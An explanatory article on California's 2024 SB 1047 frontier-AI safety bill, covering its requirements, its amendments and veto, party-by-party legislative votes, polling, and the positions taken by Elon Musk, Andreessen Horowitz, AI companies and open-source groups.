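# How California's SB 1047 divided parties and ideological camps over AI regulation

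## What SB 1047 proposed and who was expected to support it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill introduced by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable and most expensive to train at a given time, to take precautions against a short list of catastrophes that the models might cause or help people cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

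Partly because Congress had done little about AI, SB 1047 attracted film stars and a former Speaker of the US House, Nancy Pelosi, which is rare for a state technology bill. *Battle rages over US's first binding AI safety bill in California*, a report from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, Context, described the bill as "upending the usual coalitions". Pelosi had joined pro-Trump venture capitalists in trying to kill it, while Elon Musk had endorsed it, alongside labour groups and the National Organization for Women.

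### What the bill required

Much of the dispute was about whom the bill would regulate. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also set rules for operators of large computing clusters. The smallest cluster in that category, capable of 10^20 operations per second, would need about eleven and a half days at its theoretical maximum to reach 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on new data, could also produce a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. The California Assembly Committee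 on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), described the bill's target as models so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist".

The bill also set a high threshold for harm. A "critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

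Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

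The bill held developers throughout to the negligence-law standard of "reasonable care", which meant they had to act as a careful party would but did not have to guarantee safety. In deciding whether a developer had met this standard, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive.

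Several provisions were meant to check that developers followed their protocols. The bill required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Developers could not stop employees from telling the state about violations or serious dangers, or punish them for doing so. This protection also applied to contractors and unpaid advisers, and it covered warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including models below the thresholds.

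The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages and for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model right at the threshold, those maximums come to about $10 million and $30 million. The civil penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Injunctions had no such condition, so the state could have gone to court earlier to stop a violation.

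The bill also covered CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups access to machines they could not afford. Supporters often listed it among the bill's benefits, but the final text only set up a 14-member consortium to draft a plan for it, and that depended on funding in a future state budget.

Open models, which anyone can download and alter, posed the hardest problem. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled, so Meta, for example, would not have needed a way to switch off a copy of its Llama model on a stranger's computer. The duty of care was broader and covered "derivatives", including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some copies that other people had fine-tuned. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, objected in Roll Call's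 *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) that a developer might run every proper test and still be liable after somebody else modified the model. Supporters could answer that the bill required reasonable care, not control over strangers. But it left courts to decide how much care an open release demanded, and nobody could predict what they would decide.

### From introduction to veto

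Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Opposition from the technology industry grew over the summer as the bill moved through the Assembly. The June version required developers to send certifications of compliance to a new Frontier Model Division inside the state government. Developers would certify under penalty of perjury (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*), and critics often attacked this clause.

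On 15 August Wiener agreed to a large set of amendments. They removed the perjury penalty and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, according to the bill campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They also eliminated the Frontier Model Division. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that many of the changes followed suggestions from the AI company Anthropic.

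The amendments removed the proposed regulator but kept a Board of Frontier Models, with the power to approve or block new thresholds and audit rules. The board grew from five members in the June version to nine in the final text. Press accounts tended to mention only the regulator's removal. At least one change over the summer made the bill stricter, moving the start of outside audits from 2028 to 2026.

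The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, 30 to 9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and not by how people used them.

### The line-up that party politics suggested

The ordinary pattern of American politics suggested that Democrats would support SB 1047, because they usually favour regulating large companies, and that Republicans, business groups, and technology executives and investors would oppose it. On paper, the bill looked like a normal Democratic measure, since all four of its legislative authors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

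The national parties' positions on AI also suggested that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support the bill. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies that built powerful models to test them for safety and share the results with the government. The Republican platform, adopted on 15 July 2024, included a two-sentence passage on AI that promised to repeal the order as "dangerous" and a hindrance to innovation. The Democratic platform, ratified in August, listed the order among the administration's achievements, though Tech Policy Press noted that technology was not a major priority in the 92-page document. The Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) highlighted a passage in which the administration took credit for asking the federal standards agency to develop pre-release tests for powerful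 models.

*AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein in technology* (Quach, 2024) quoted Wiener in June arguing that California needed a statute because any president can change an executive order and because Trump and his team did not care about protecting the public from AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, made the same point about a future administration. For a Democrat who expected Trump to win, SB 1047 was a way to preserve part of Biden's policy in the state where much of the industry worked.

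The candidates gave less clear signals than their platforms did. Quach recalled that Trump had called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". Kamala Harris, who replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, told her party's convention that she would make sure America, not China, won the competition over technologies such as AI, GZERO Media reported. Both campaigns were courting Silicon Valley, according to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster.

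The Biden White House, the Harris campaign and both parties' national committees appear to have made no public statement for or against SB 1047, and Trump's campaign declined to comment when Quach asked. Pelosi and the other House Democrats who opposed the bill spoke for themselves. The lack of a party position probably made it easier for Democrats to split, since no one in the national leadership had told them which side to take.

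The forecast about business also needs qualifying, because companies had not fought every AI safety measure. Many members of the California Chamber of Commerce had supported Biden's order and the voluntary safety commitments that the White House negotiated in 2023, according to CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence*. Supporters of SB 1047 used this to argue that the bill merely put into law what most developers had already promised to do (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If they were right, companies objected less to testing than to being legally liable for doing it badly, and to a state rather than Congress setting the rules.

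### How the actors actually lined up

In the table, the "expected side" is the simple forecast, based on party for politicians, commercial interest for companies and investors, and stated purpose for campaign groups. The "actual side" is each actor's position in August and September 2024, unless the table gives another date.

| Actor | Party or camp | Expected side | Actual side |
|---|---|---|---|
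| Scott Wiener and three Senate coauthors | Democrats | For | For |
| Nancy Pelosi | Democrat, former House Speaker | For | Against |
| Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other House members from California | Democrats | For | Against |
| London Breed, mayor of San Francisco | Democrat | For | Against |
| Gavin Newsom | Democrat, governor | For | Vetoed it |
| White House and Harris campaign | Democrats | For | No known position |
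| Trump campaign | Republican | Against | Declined to comment in June |
| Elon Musk | Owner of the AI company xAI, Trump supporter | Against | For, with some reluctance |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Technology investors | Against | Against |
| Google, Meta and OpenAI | AI developers | Against | Against |
| Anthropic | AI developer | Against | Cautiously for, after the amendments |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Trade associations | Against | Against |
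| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Campaign groups, the bill's sponsors | For | For |
| Labour groups and the National Organization for Women | Usual allies of Democrats | For | For |
| More than 125 actors, directors and musicians | Entertainment, with prominent Democrats among them | For | For |
| Mozilla | Open-source non-profit | For | Against |
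| Leading AI researchers | No party | Unclear | Split |

The forecast is accurate for investors, trade associations and campaign groups, but not for Democratic politicians outside the legislature. Musk and Anthropic are the exceptions on the business side, though in July Goldman still counted Anthropic among the companies that had stepped back from the bill. OpenAI's position is also not quite as predictable as it looks, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023. Among researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun of Meta opposed it.

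### Two ideas from coalition politics

A cross-cutting issue divides each party internally instead of dividing one party from the other. Trade agreements and government surveillance have often done this in the United States. SB 1047 clearly split the Democrats. Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters* described them as divided at the local and national level when Breed came out against the bill on the same day that Musk came out for it. It is harder to tell from national politics whether the bill split Republicans, since few outside California seem to have taken a public position. Musk and Marc Andreessen both supported Trump and disagreed about the bill, but neither held office, so the votes of Republican state legislators are better evidence.

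A coalition of convenience is a set of groups that back the same measure for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic account in 1983, calling the pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" after laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed competition for a day. The two groups didn't need to meet or even like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers profited from them.

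Most of the companies that were supposed to benefit from SB 1047 opposed it, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all lobbied against it. Critics of the bill suspected that heavy safety rules would entrench a few rich developers, with people sincerely worried about catastrophe providing moral cover. The bill's supporters had different reasons for backing it, but most had no obvious commercial reason.

Yandle's pattern fits the opposition better. Investors and large developers had money at stake, while Mozilla and some academics could argue in public for small developers and open research. The eight House Democrats added a complaint that the bill neglected present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. Afterwards, these groups wanted largely different things from AI policy. Surman told Roll Call that Mozilla favoured regulating AI and that California could lead in it, while Andreessen thanked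 Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism" and "doomerism".

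## How state legislators and voters divided by party

California legislators divided over SB 1047 much more along party lines than national figures did. Democrats cast most of the aye votes at every stage where the party split is known. Republicans mostly abstained in the spring and voted no by the end of August.

### The committee votes and the first Senate vote

These are the votes that advanced the bill, with totals from FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

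| Date (2024) | Vote | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
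| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Most Republicans in the early committees did not vote on SB 1047. A California bill needs a fixed number of ayes to pass, so not voting hurts it as much as voting no, without putting the legislator on record as an opponent. The low count of noes therefore makes the early results look closer to consensus than they were.

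On 23 April, two Republicans joined nine Democrats in voting for the bill, while three Republicans and two Democrats were absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. Two out of five is the highest share of Republican support in any vote with a known party split. On 16 May, all five Democrats on the Appropriations Committee voted aye. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* records no vote from either Republican on the committee, one of whom was Brian Jones, the Senate minority leader. Ten days earlier, the same committee had voted 7 to 0 to place the bill on its "suspense file", a holding list for bills that cost the state money, so its Republicans were apparently willing to vote on procedure but not on the bill itself.

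In the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June, all eight Democrats voted for the bill and the three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, did not vote, according to Open States. Ten weeks later, all three Republicans voted no on the Assembly floor, as did Jacqui Irwin, one of the Democrats who had supported the bill in committee.

The Senate vote of 21 May was the most lopsided of the three floor votes, with 32 ayes, one no and seven absences, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Senate then had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans, so the simplest reading is that every Democrat voted aye, one Republican voted no and the other seven were absent. The totals alone do not prove this, because any Republican ayes could have offset an equal number of Democrats who did not vote aye.

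Opposition grew as the bill became weaker. At least eight senators who had not voted no in May did so on 29 August, two weeks after Wiener's amendments. Increased public attention explains this better than the bill's content does. Few people outside the industry were paying attention in May, but by late August senators would have found it harder to pass off an abstention as indifference. Republicans also had less reason to hold back once prominent Democrats had publicly attacked the bill.

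### The Assembly vote of 28 August

The *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the California State Assembly's official record, lists every member who voted but not their parties, which are easy to add. The Assembly had 62 Democrats, 17 Republicans and one empty seat.

Democrats voted 46 to seven for the bill, with nine not voting. Republicans voted nine to two against it, with six not voting. The two Republicans who voted for it were Devon Mathis, from the Central Valley, and Marie Waldron, from San Diego County. Both were in their last months in the Assembly, which may have freed them from party pressure, although Jim Patterson, another departing Republican, voted no. The seven Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia.

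Most of the abstentions look deliberate. The Journal lists 13 of the 15 non-voters, seven Democrats and six Republicans, as voting on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047. The six Republicans included James Gallagher, their leader in the Assembly. The other two non-voters, Democrats Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were on sick leave, and Ortega had voted for the bill in committee. The seven Democratic abstentions mattered because the bill finished six votes short of the 54 needed in the Assembly to override a veto.

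Scholars of Congress usually define a party vote as one in which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other. The vote on SB 1047 easily meets that definition, because 87 percent of the Democrats who voted supported the bill and 82 percent of the Republicans who voted opposed it. The table compares SB 1047 with four other bills from the same day's Journal, showing ayes, noes and members not voting, in that order.

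| Bill | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1337, on elections | 55–0–7 | 0–17–0 |
| AB 1840, on housing aid | 53–1–8 | 0–17–0 |
| AB 2655, on deceptive election content online | 59–0–3 | 0–8–9 |
| SB 918, on social media platforms | 58–0–4 | 17–0–0 |
| SB 1047 | 46–7–9 | 2–9–6 |

All 17 Republicans voted for the social media bill, so they did not oppose every rule for technology companies. They were also less united against SB 1047 than against the bills on elections and housing. The seven Democratic votes against SB 1047 stand out most in the table, because California Democrats very rarely vote against a colleague's bill. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom that covers the state government, calculated in 2024 that sitting Democratic legislators had voted against bills less than 1 percent of the time since 2017. At that rate, a typical bill would draw fewer than one Democratic no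 vote.

Democrats in Congress may have influenced some of the seven. Low and Rivas were running for House seats held by Anna Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas, who had signed the House Democrats' letter against the bill. This is only suggestive, because Laura Friedman, another Assembly Democrat running for Congress, voted aye. McCarty was running for mayor of Sacramento, where the AI industry has a much smaller presence.

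Geography doesn't explain the Democratic no votes either. Low was the only Assembly Democrat from the Bay Area to vote no, whereas the region should have produced most of the no votes if local industry had been decisive. Matt Haney and Phil Ting, who represented San Francisco, voted for the bill even though Pelosi and Mayor London Breed, who had largely the same constituents, opposed it. Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto, also voted for it.

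### The final Senate vote and the conflicting totals

By the final vote on 29 August, the Senate had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, since Marie Alvarado-Gil had left the Democrats earlier that month. The official total was 30 ayes and nine noes, with one senator not voting. This is again consistent with a party-line vote, in which every Republican voted no and all but one Democrat voted aye.

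Democrats provided enough votes to pass SB 1047 in both chambers without Republican support. The Senate needs 21 votes to pass an ordinary bill, and even if all nine Republicans voted aye, the other 21 ayes must have come from Democrats. In the Assembly, the bill needed 41 votes and Democrats provided 46.

Published totals for these votes differ. For the Assembly, some accounts give 41–9 and others 49–15, while the bill's official history and the Journal give 48–16. The Assembly issued corrected editions of that day's Journal in September and December, and both list the same names.

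The 41–9 figure is probably a count taken while members were still voting. It totals only 50 votes, and 41 ayes is the minimum needed to pass the bill, so a reporter watching the tally could reasonably have announced the result then. The 49–15 figure comes from a press release by Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. It totals 64 votes, as the official count does, so the two differ by one member, whom the office counted as an aye and the Journal lists as a no. Either that member switched or the office made a mistake. A mistake seems slightly more likely, because the Journal records vote changes on several other bills that day but none on SB 1047.

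Wiener's office announced a Senate vote of 29–9, but the official history lists 30–9. A senator who added an aye after the announcement would explain the difference. None of these discrepancies affects the outcome, but the totals to use are 48–16 for the Assembly and 30–9 for the Senate.

### Whether the vote was bipartisan

Wiener's office issued releases calling both final votes "bipartisan". In the first, Sunny Gandhi of the youth group Encode Justice praised a bipartisan floor vote "in both houses". That release came out before the Senate's final vote, so Gandhi must have meant the Senate's 32–1 vote in May, which was probably one-sided mainly because Republicans did not vote.

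The Assembly vote was bipartisan in the literal sense, since two Republicans voted for the bill, as two had done in the Senate committee in April. But they cast only about 4 percent of the 48 votes in favor, and the bill would have passed comfortably without them. The case for calling the Senate vote bipartisan is weaker still, because Democrats alone could account for the final total. LegiScan, which classifies bills by their authors' parties, labels SB 1047 "partisan", and the roll calls mostly support that label.

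Opposition to SB 1047 in the legislature was more bipartisan than support for it. Of the 16 Assembly members who voted no, nine were Republicans and seven were Democrats. The group was small, and there is no sign that its members worked together. They lost the Assembly vote, but the governor later vetoed the bill.

### What voters thought

In its release on the final vote, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for the bill, but it gave no figures. The claim that support was overwhelming is easier to defend than the claim that it was bipartisan.

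The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed about 1,000 Californians on the bill three times in the summer of 2024. It found 59 percent in favour and 20 percent against in July, 65 to 25 in early August, and 70 to 13 in late August. Critics objected that the institute's question made the bill sound like simple common sense. The California Chamber of Commerce's own poll found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against, but supporters objected that its question was slanted against the bill. A poll with wording agreed by both sides found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. This is the best single estimate because neither side could slant the question by itself.

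Republicans make up only about a quarter of California's registered voters, so a result of 62 to 25 could come from an electorate divided along party lines. The late August result does not fit such a split. Even if all of the 13 percent who opposed the bill had been Republicans, they would have been only about half of the Republicans in a typical sample. At least with that wording, Republican voters were much less hostile to SB 1047 than Republican legislators were.

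National surveys from 2025 show a similar pattern and report results by party. In a Gallup survey that spring, respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Nearly nine in ten Democrats and about eight in ten Republicans chose the rules. That gap of about ten points is small by the standards of American politics, though the question was broad, and supporting rules in general does not imply support for a particular law.

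In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Rising concern among Democrats had closed the gap by 2025, when about half of each party felt that way.

Republicans and Democrats disagree about who should be trusted to regulate AI. Slightly more than half of Republicans told Pew in 2025 that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with little more than a third of Democrats. Republicans do not usually trust federal regulators more than Democrats do. The most likely reason for the gap is that Trump was president, in which case it measures confidence in the administration and could reverse under a Democrat. It is not good evidence that Republicans want more regulation or that Democrats want less.

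### Why the three groups behaved differently

National figures disagreed over SB 1047 even within their own parties. State legislators voted mostly with their parties, while voters mostly agreed across party lines.

The public argument over SB 1047 made Democrats look more evenly divided than they were. Most of the politicians and executives who spoke out had a direct interest in AI or a long involvement with it, while others were free to stay silent. The eight House Democrats who signed the letter were a fifth of California's Democrats in the House, and most of the others said nothing. News coverage also favoured surprising cases, so a Democrat who attacked a Democratic bill got more attention than one who quietly supported it.

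Legislators have to deal with every bill that reaches the floor, usually with little time to study it. On 28 August the Assembly spent at most 15 minutes on SB 1047, in a session that covered well over a hundred measures. When time is this short, the party of a bill's author and the advice of colleagues strongly influence how members vote. Wiener, a Democrat, was asking for votes from fellow Democrats who might soon need his. Members with doubts could abstain, as seven Democrats seem to have done.

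Voters had no stake in the bill's details and no clear signal from their party. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that the public divides by party when party leaders do, because people who follow politics pick up their own side's arguments and resist the other's. In 2024 voters had few such arguments to pick up, since neither presidential campaign had taken a position on the bill. They relied instead on a general wish for caution about a new technology, which people in both parties shared.

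Zaller's account also implies that this agreement should weaken once the parties take opposing sides. Trump repealed Biden's order on AI in January 2025 and made fewer rules for developers a stated goal, yet a few months later most Republicans still told Gallup that they preferred safety rules to faster development. They had probably not heard Trump's position, rather than heard and rejected it, because few voters were following AI policy closely. For the same reason, voters' support for safety rules put little pressure on legislators. An Assembly member who voted against SB 1047 opposed a majority of Californians, but had little reason to expect many of them to remember the vote at the next election.

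## Elon Musk, venture investors and AI companies

Most state legislators voted with their parties on SB 1047, but technology executives and investors did not split along party lines. Elon Musk supported the bill and Marc Andreessen opposed it, although the two had endorsed Donald Trump within three days of each other in July 2024. Several of the industry's leading Democratic donors also opposed the bill.

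### Musk's post of 26 August 2024

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, backed SB 1047 two days before the Assembly voted on it. He wrote on X that the bill was a "tough call" and that his view would upset some people, but that California "should probably pass" it. He added that he had argued for over 20 years that AI should be regulated like any other product that might endanger the public. Hetzner (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that the bill had gained a powerful supporter at a critical moment.

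Musk's endorsement was very cautious by his standards. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) quoted further posts in which he called it a "bitter pill" and pointed out that most of xAI's team worked in Palo Alto, so the bill would affect his own company. He discussed none of the bill's provisions, and there is no sign that he lobbied legislators or the governor.

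Musk backed the bill although he was no ally of its author, Scott Wiener. The two had already clashed over a California law about whether schools tell parents when a child changes gender identity. Musk seems to have called Wiener an "utter scumbag" about a month after endorsing the bill. Grimes (2024), in *Elon Musk on California's Flagrant Sen. Scott Wiener*, reported the insult on 30 September, the day after the veto. White and Korte (2024), in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, wrote that Musk backed the bill despite the insult, which makes it sound as if the insult came first.

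Musk's endorsement is harder to square with his support for Trump, which he had announced on 13 July. The Republican platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's AI order, so Musk was backing both a candidate who meant to end the federal testing rules and a state bill that would have replaced some of them. He never publicly explained how he reconciled the two. They are compatible if AI was a minor reason for his support of Trump, or if he expected to change Trump's mind once Trump was in office. Quach had raised the second possibility in June, when Musk and Trump were discussing an advisory role.

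### Why Musk supported it

Musk said he supported the bill because he had long favored regulating AI, and much of his record supports this. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he was worried about who would control advanced AI. He also gave millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, which supported SB 1047, as Quach reported. His claim to have advocated regulation for more than 20 years is probably an exaggeration, since his first widely reported call for it dates from 2014. Still, that was long before he had an AI company of his own to protect or promote.

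Musk's conduct fits the explanation less well. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* noted that he had called for a six-month pause in AI development while his own projects went ahead, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals used. That could be hypocrisy, but someone who thinks AI is dangerous and that slowing down unilaterally would achieve nothing has good reason both to race and to want a law that restrains everyone, as SB 1047 would have done.

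A more cynical explanation is that Musk wanted to hurt OpenAI. He had fallen out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had sued the company twice, according to Hetzner. The timing also suggests this motive, since OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill only five days earlier. But SB 1047 would have done little to help xAI catch up. It did not limit how fast companies could train models, and it applied to every developer above the same thresholds. xAI was likely to cross them, having raised $6 billion in May and just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. It would also have had more new work to do than OpenAI, which already had a written safety framework of the kind the bill required, while xAI had published none.

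Musk also had a personal connection to the bill through Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's main backers. Hendrycks was the safety adviser to xAI, so he was unusually well placed to explain the bill to Musk. There is no public evidence that he asked for the endorsement, and Musk had held similar views for years before they worked together. Hendrycks's influence would help explain why Musk took a position on this bill, since state technology bills seldom interest him, but Musk's long-standing fear of AI better explains why he supported it.

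### What the endorsement changed

Musk's post doesn't seem to have changed many votes. The Assembly's Republicans were the legislators most likely to follow a prominent Trump supporter, but most of those who voted on 28 August voted no. The Democrats who passed the bill had little reason to follow him.

Musk was also poorly placed to persuade Gavin Newsom, because the two had quarrelled publicly that summer over a doctored campaign video of Kamala Harris that Musk had shared. His endorsement of SB 1047 mattered more in the public debate, where it made it difficult to describe the bill as an attack by people who disliked technology. Musk was among the most famous technology entrepreneurs, was building a frontier model himself, and generally disliked Californian regulation. His support also gave the press a simple example of how the bill had disrupted the usual alliances, which probably made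 the disruption look greater than it was.

### The case made by Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, which invests in young technology companies. They belonged to the tech right, the technology investors and executives who support Republicans and mostly oppose AI regulation. Unlike Musk, they gave technology policy as a main reason for supporting Trump, so their opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with their choice of candidate. But Horowitz announced in October that he would also donate to groups backing Harris.

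Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made its fullest case against SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August and signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm had more than $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. Ramaswamy was responding to the bill as it stood before the August amendments, and several of his objections applied more strongly to that draft than to the final text.

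His main claim was that SB 1047 would regulate start-ups, despite Wiener's assurances. He called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless, because many AI start-ups had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted what a company spent on computing for a single model, not what it had raised. He also argued that the computing used to train leading models was growing 4.1-fold a year, so the bill would soon cover many more of them. At that rate, a successor to Meta's largest Llama model of July 2024 would have passed 10^26 operations in about eight months.

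That much was true, and the bill's supporters expected it. But the growth would not necessarily have brought in small companies, because a model also had to cross the dollar threshold. Ramaswamy compared the bill to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now apply to a smartphone, a comparison that leaves out the dollar threshold. As computing becomes cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations eventually costs less than $100 million, and the bill would then no longer have covered it.

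One of Ramaswamy's figures was also misleading. He wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, and listed Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4. But their developers had used roughly that much computing power to train them from scratch, not to fine-tune existing models, so these examples were not evidence that start-ups would exceed the threshold by adapting other companies' models.

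His criticisms of the drafting were stronger. The August draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning and no size limit on "derivatives", which could include a lightly altered copy of a covered model. It also seemed to require a developer to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model, because the exemption for copies outside the developer's control applied only to derivatives. Wiener had told the firm that the exemption applied to covered models too. The final text extended it to them and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, so the critics got much of what they had asked for on both points.

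Ramaswamy's other arguments depended less on the draft. He thought regulating developers before they sold anything broke with how the United States had always treated software, and that existing law already punished people who built weapons or attacked computer networks. He suggested the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened trade between states and reached developers with no connection to California. He also warned that start-ups relying on a covered model might suddenly lose it if the attorney general obtained an order to shut it down. His point about existing law is the weakest, since a criminal ban on biological weapons does not require a developer to check whether its model helps people build them.

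### Open models

The investors' best argument was about open models, and many people without venture money shared it. Start-ups often build on models they can download for free. If Meta stopped releasing Llama for fear of being held liable for how others used it, those start-ups would suffer even though the bill didn't regulate them. Quach reported that Andreessen Horowitz and other firms were already talking with Wiener in June about who would be responsible for altered copies. Hemant Taneja, who runs the investment firm General Catalyst, told her that the bill threatened open models, which he saw as a source of American leadership.

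Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) raised concerns about open source in a joint letter to Wiener six days after Ramaswamy's. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing AI models. They supported the goal of responsible AI but wanted changes to the bill's text. Their involvement makes it hard to dismiss the whole open-source case as a cover for investors, although Meta and IBM had launched AI Alliance, which made a similar case when it called for a veto.

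The August amendments show why this dispute was hard to settle. According to Axios, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would not count as its developer, and any liability would stay with the original developer. This would protect start-ups but leave Meta responsible for more of what others did with Llama. Although Wiener could assure small companies that they were exempt, he could not promise that large ones would keep giving their models away.

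Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), first published by CalMatters, reported that three of the top six open models already came from China. Newsom vetoed the bill, but the veto did not preserve the American lead that Stoica wanted to protect. Chinese open models moved ahead, beginning with DeepSeek's in early 2025, though this doesn't prove that SB 1047 would have been harmless.

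### How the investors campaigned

The campaign against the bill was unusually public. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", and more than 130 founders signed it. In July it hosted an event where founders questioned Wiener. White and Korte reported that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a surprise appearance there to attack the bill.

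The founders claimed that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This came from the perjury clause, which Wiener later removed. Wiener called the claim "categorically false". Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest developer who failed to foresee some misuse would not have committed it. Ramaswamy, more careful than the founders, accepted that perjury had to be wilful but objected that executives would be swearing to guesses about the size and likelihood of future harms. He expected their lawyers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. That is a reasonable criticism of the paperwork the clause required, but it does not support the founders' claim about jail.

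Martin Casado, who led AI investment at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that there was "massive public outcry" against the bill, according to Semafor's *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*. The protests came from investors, founders and a number of academics rather than the wider public. Most Californians supported the bill in the poll that both sides had helped to word.

Opponents also lobbied privately. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom. Transformer strongly supported the bill and accused the firm of spreading outright lies about it. That accusation is too harsh for the letter of 2 August, which mixed accurate criticism of a draft with some poor arguments, but it fits the jail claim better.

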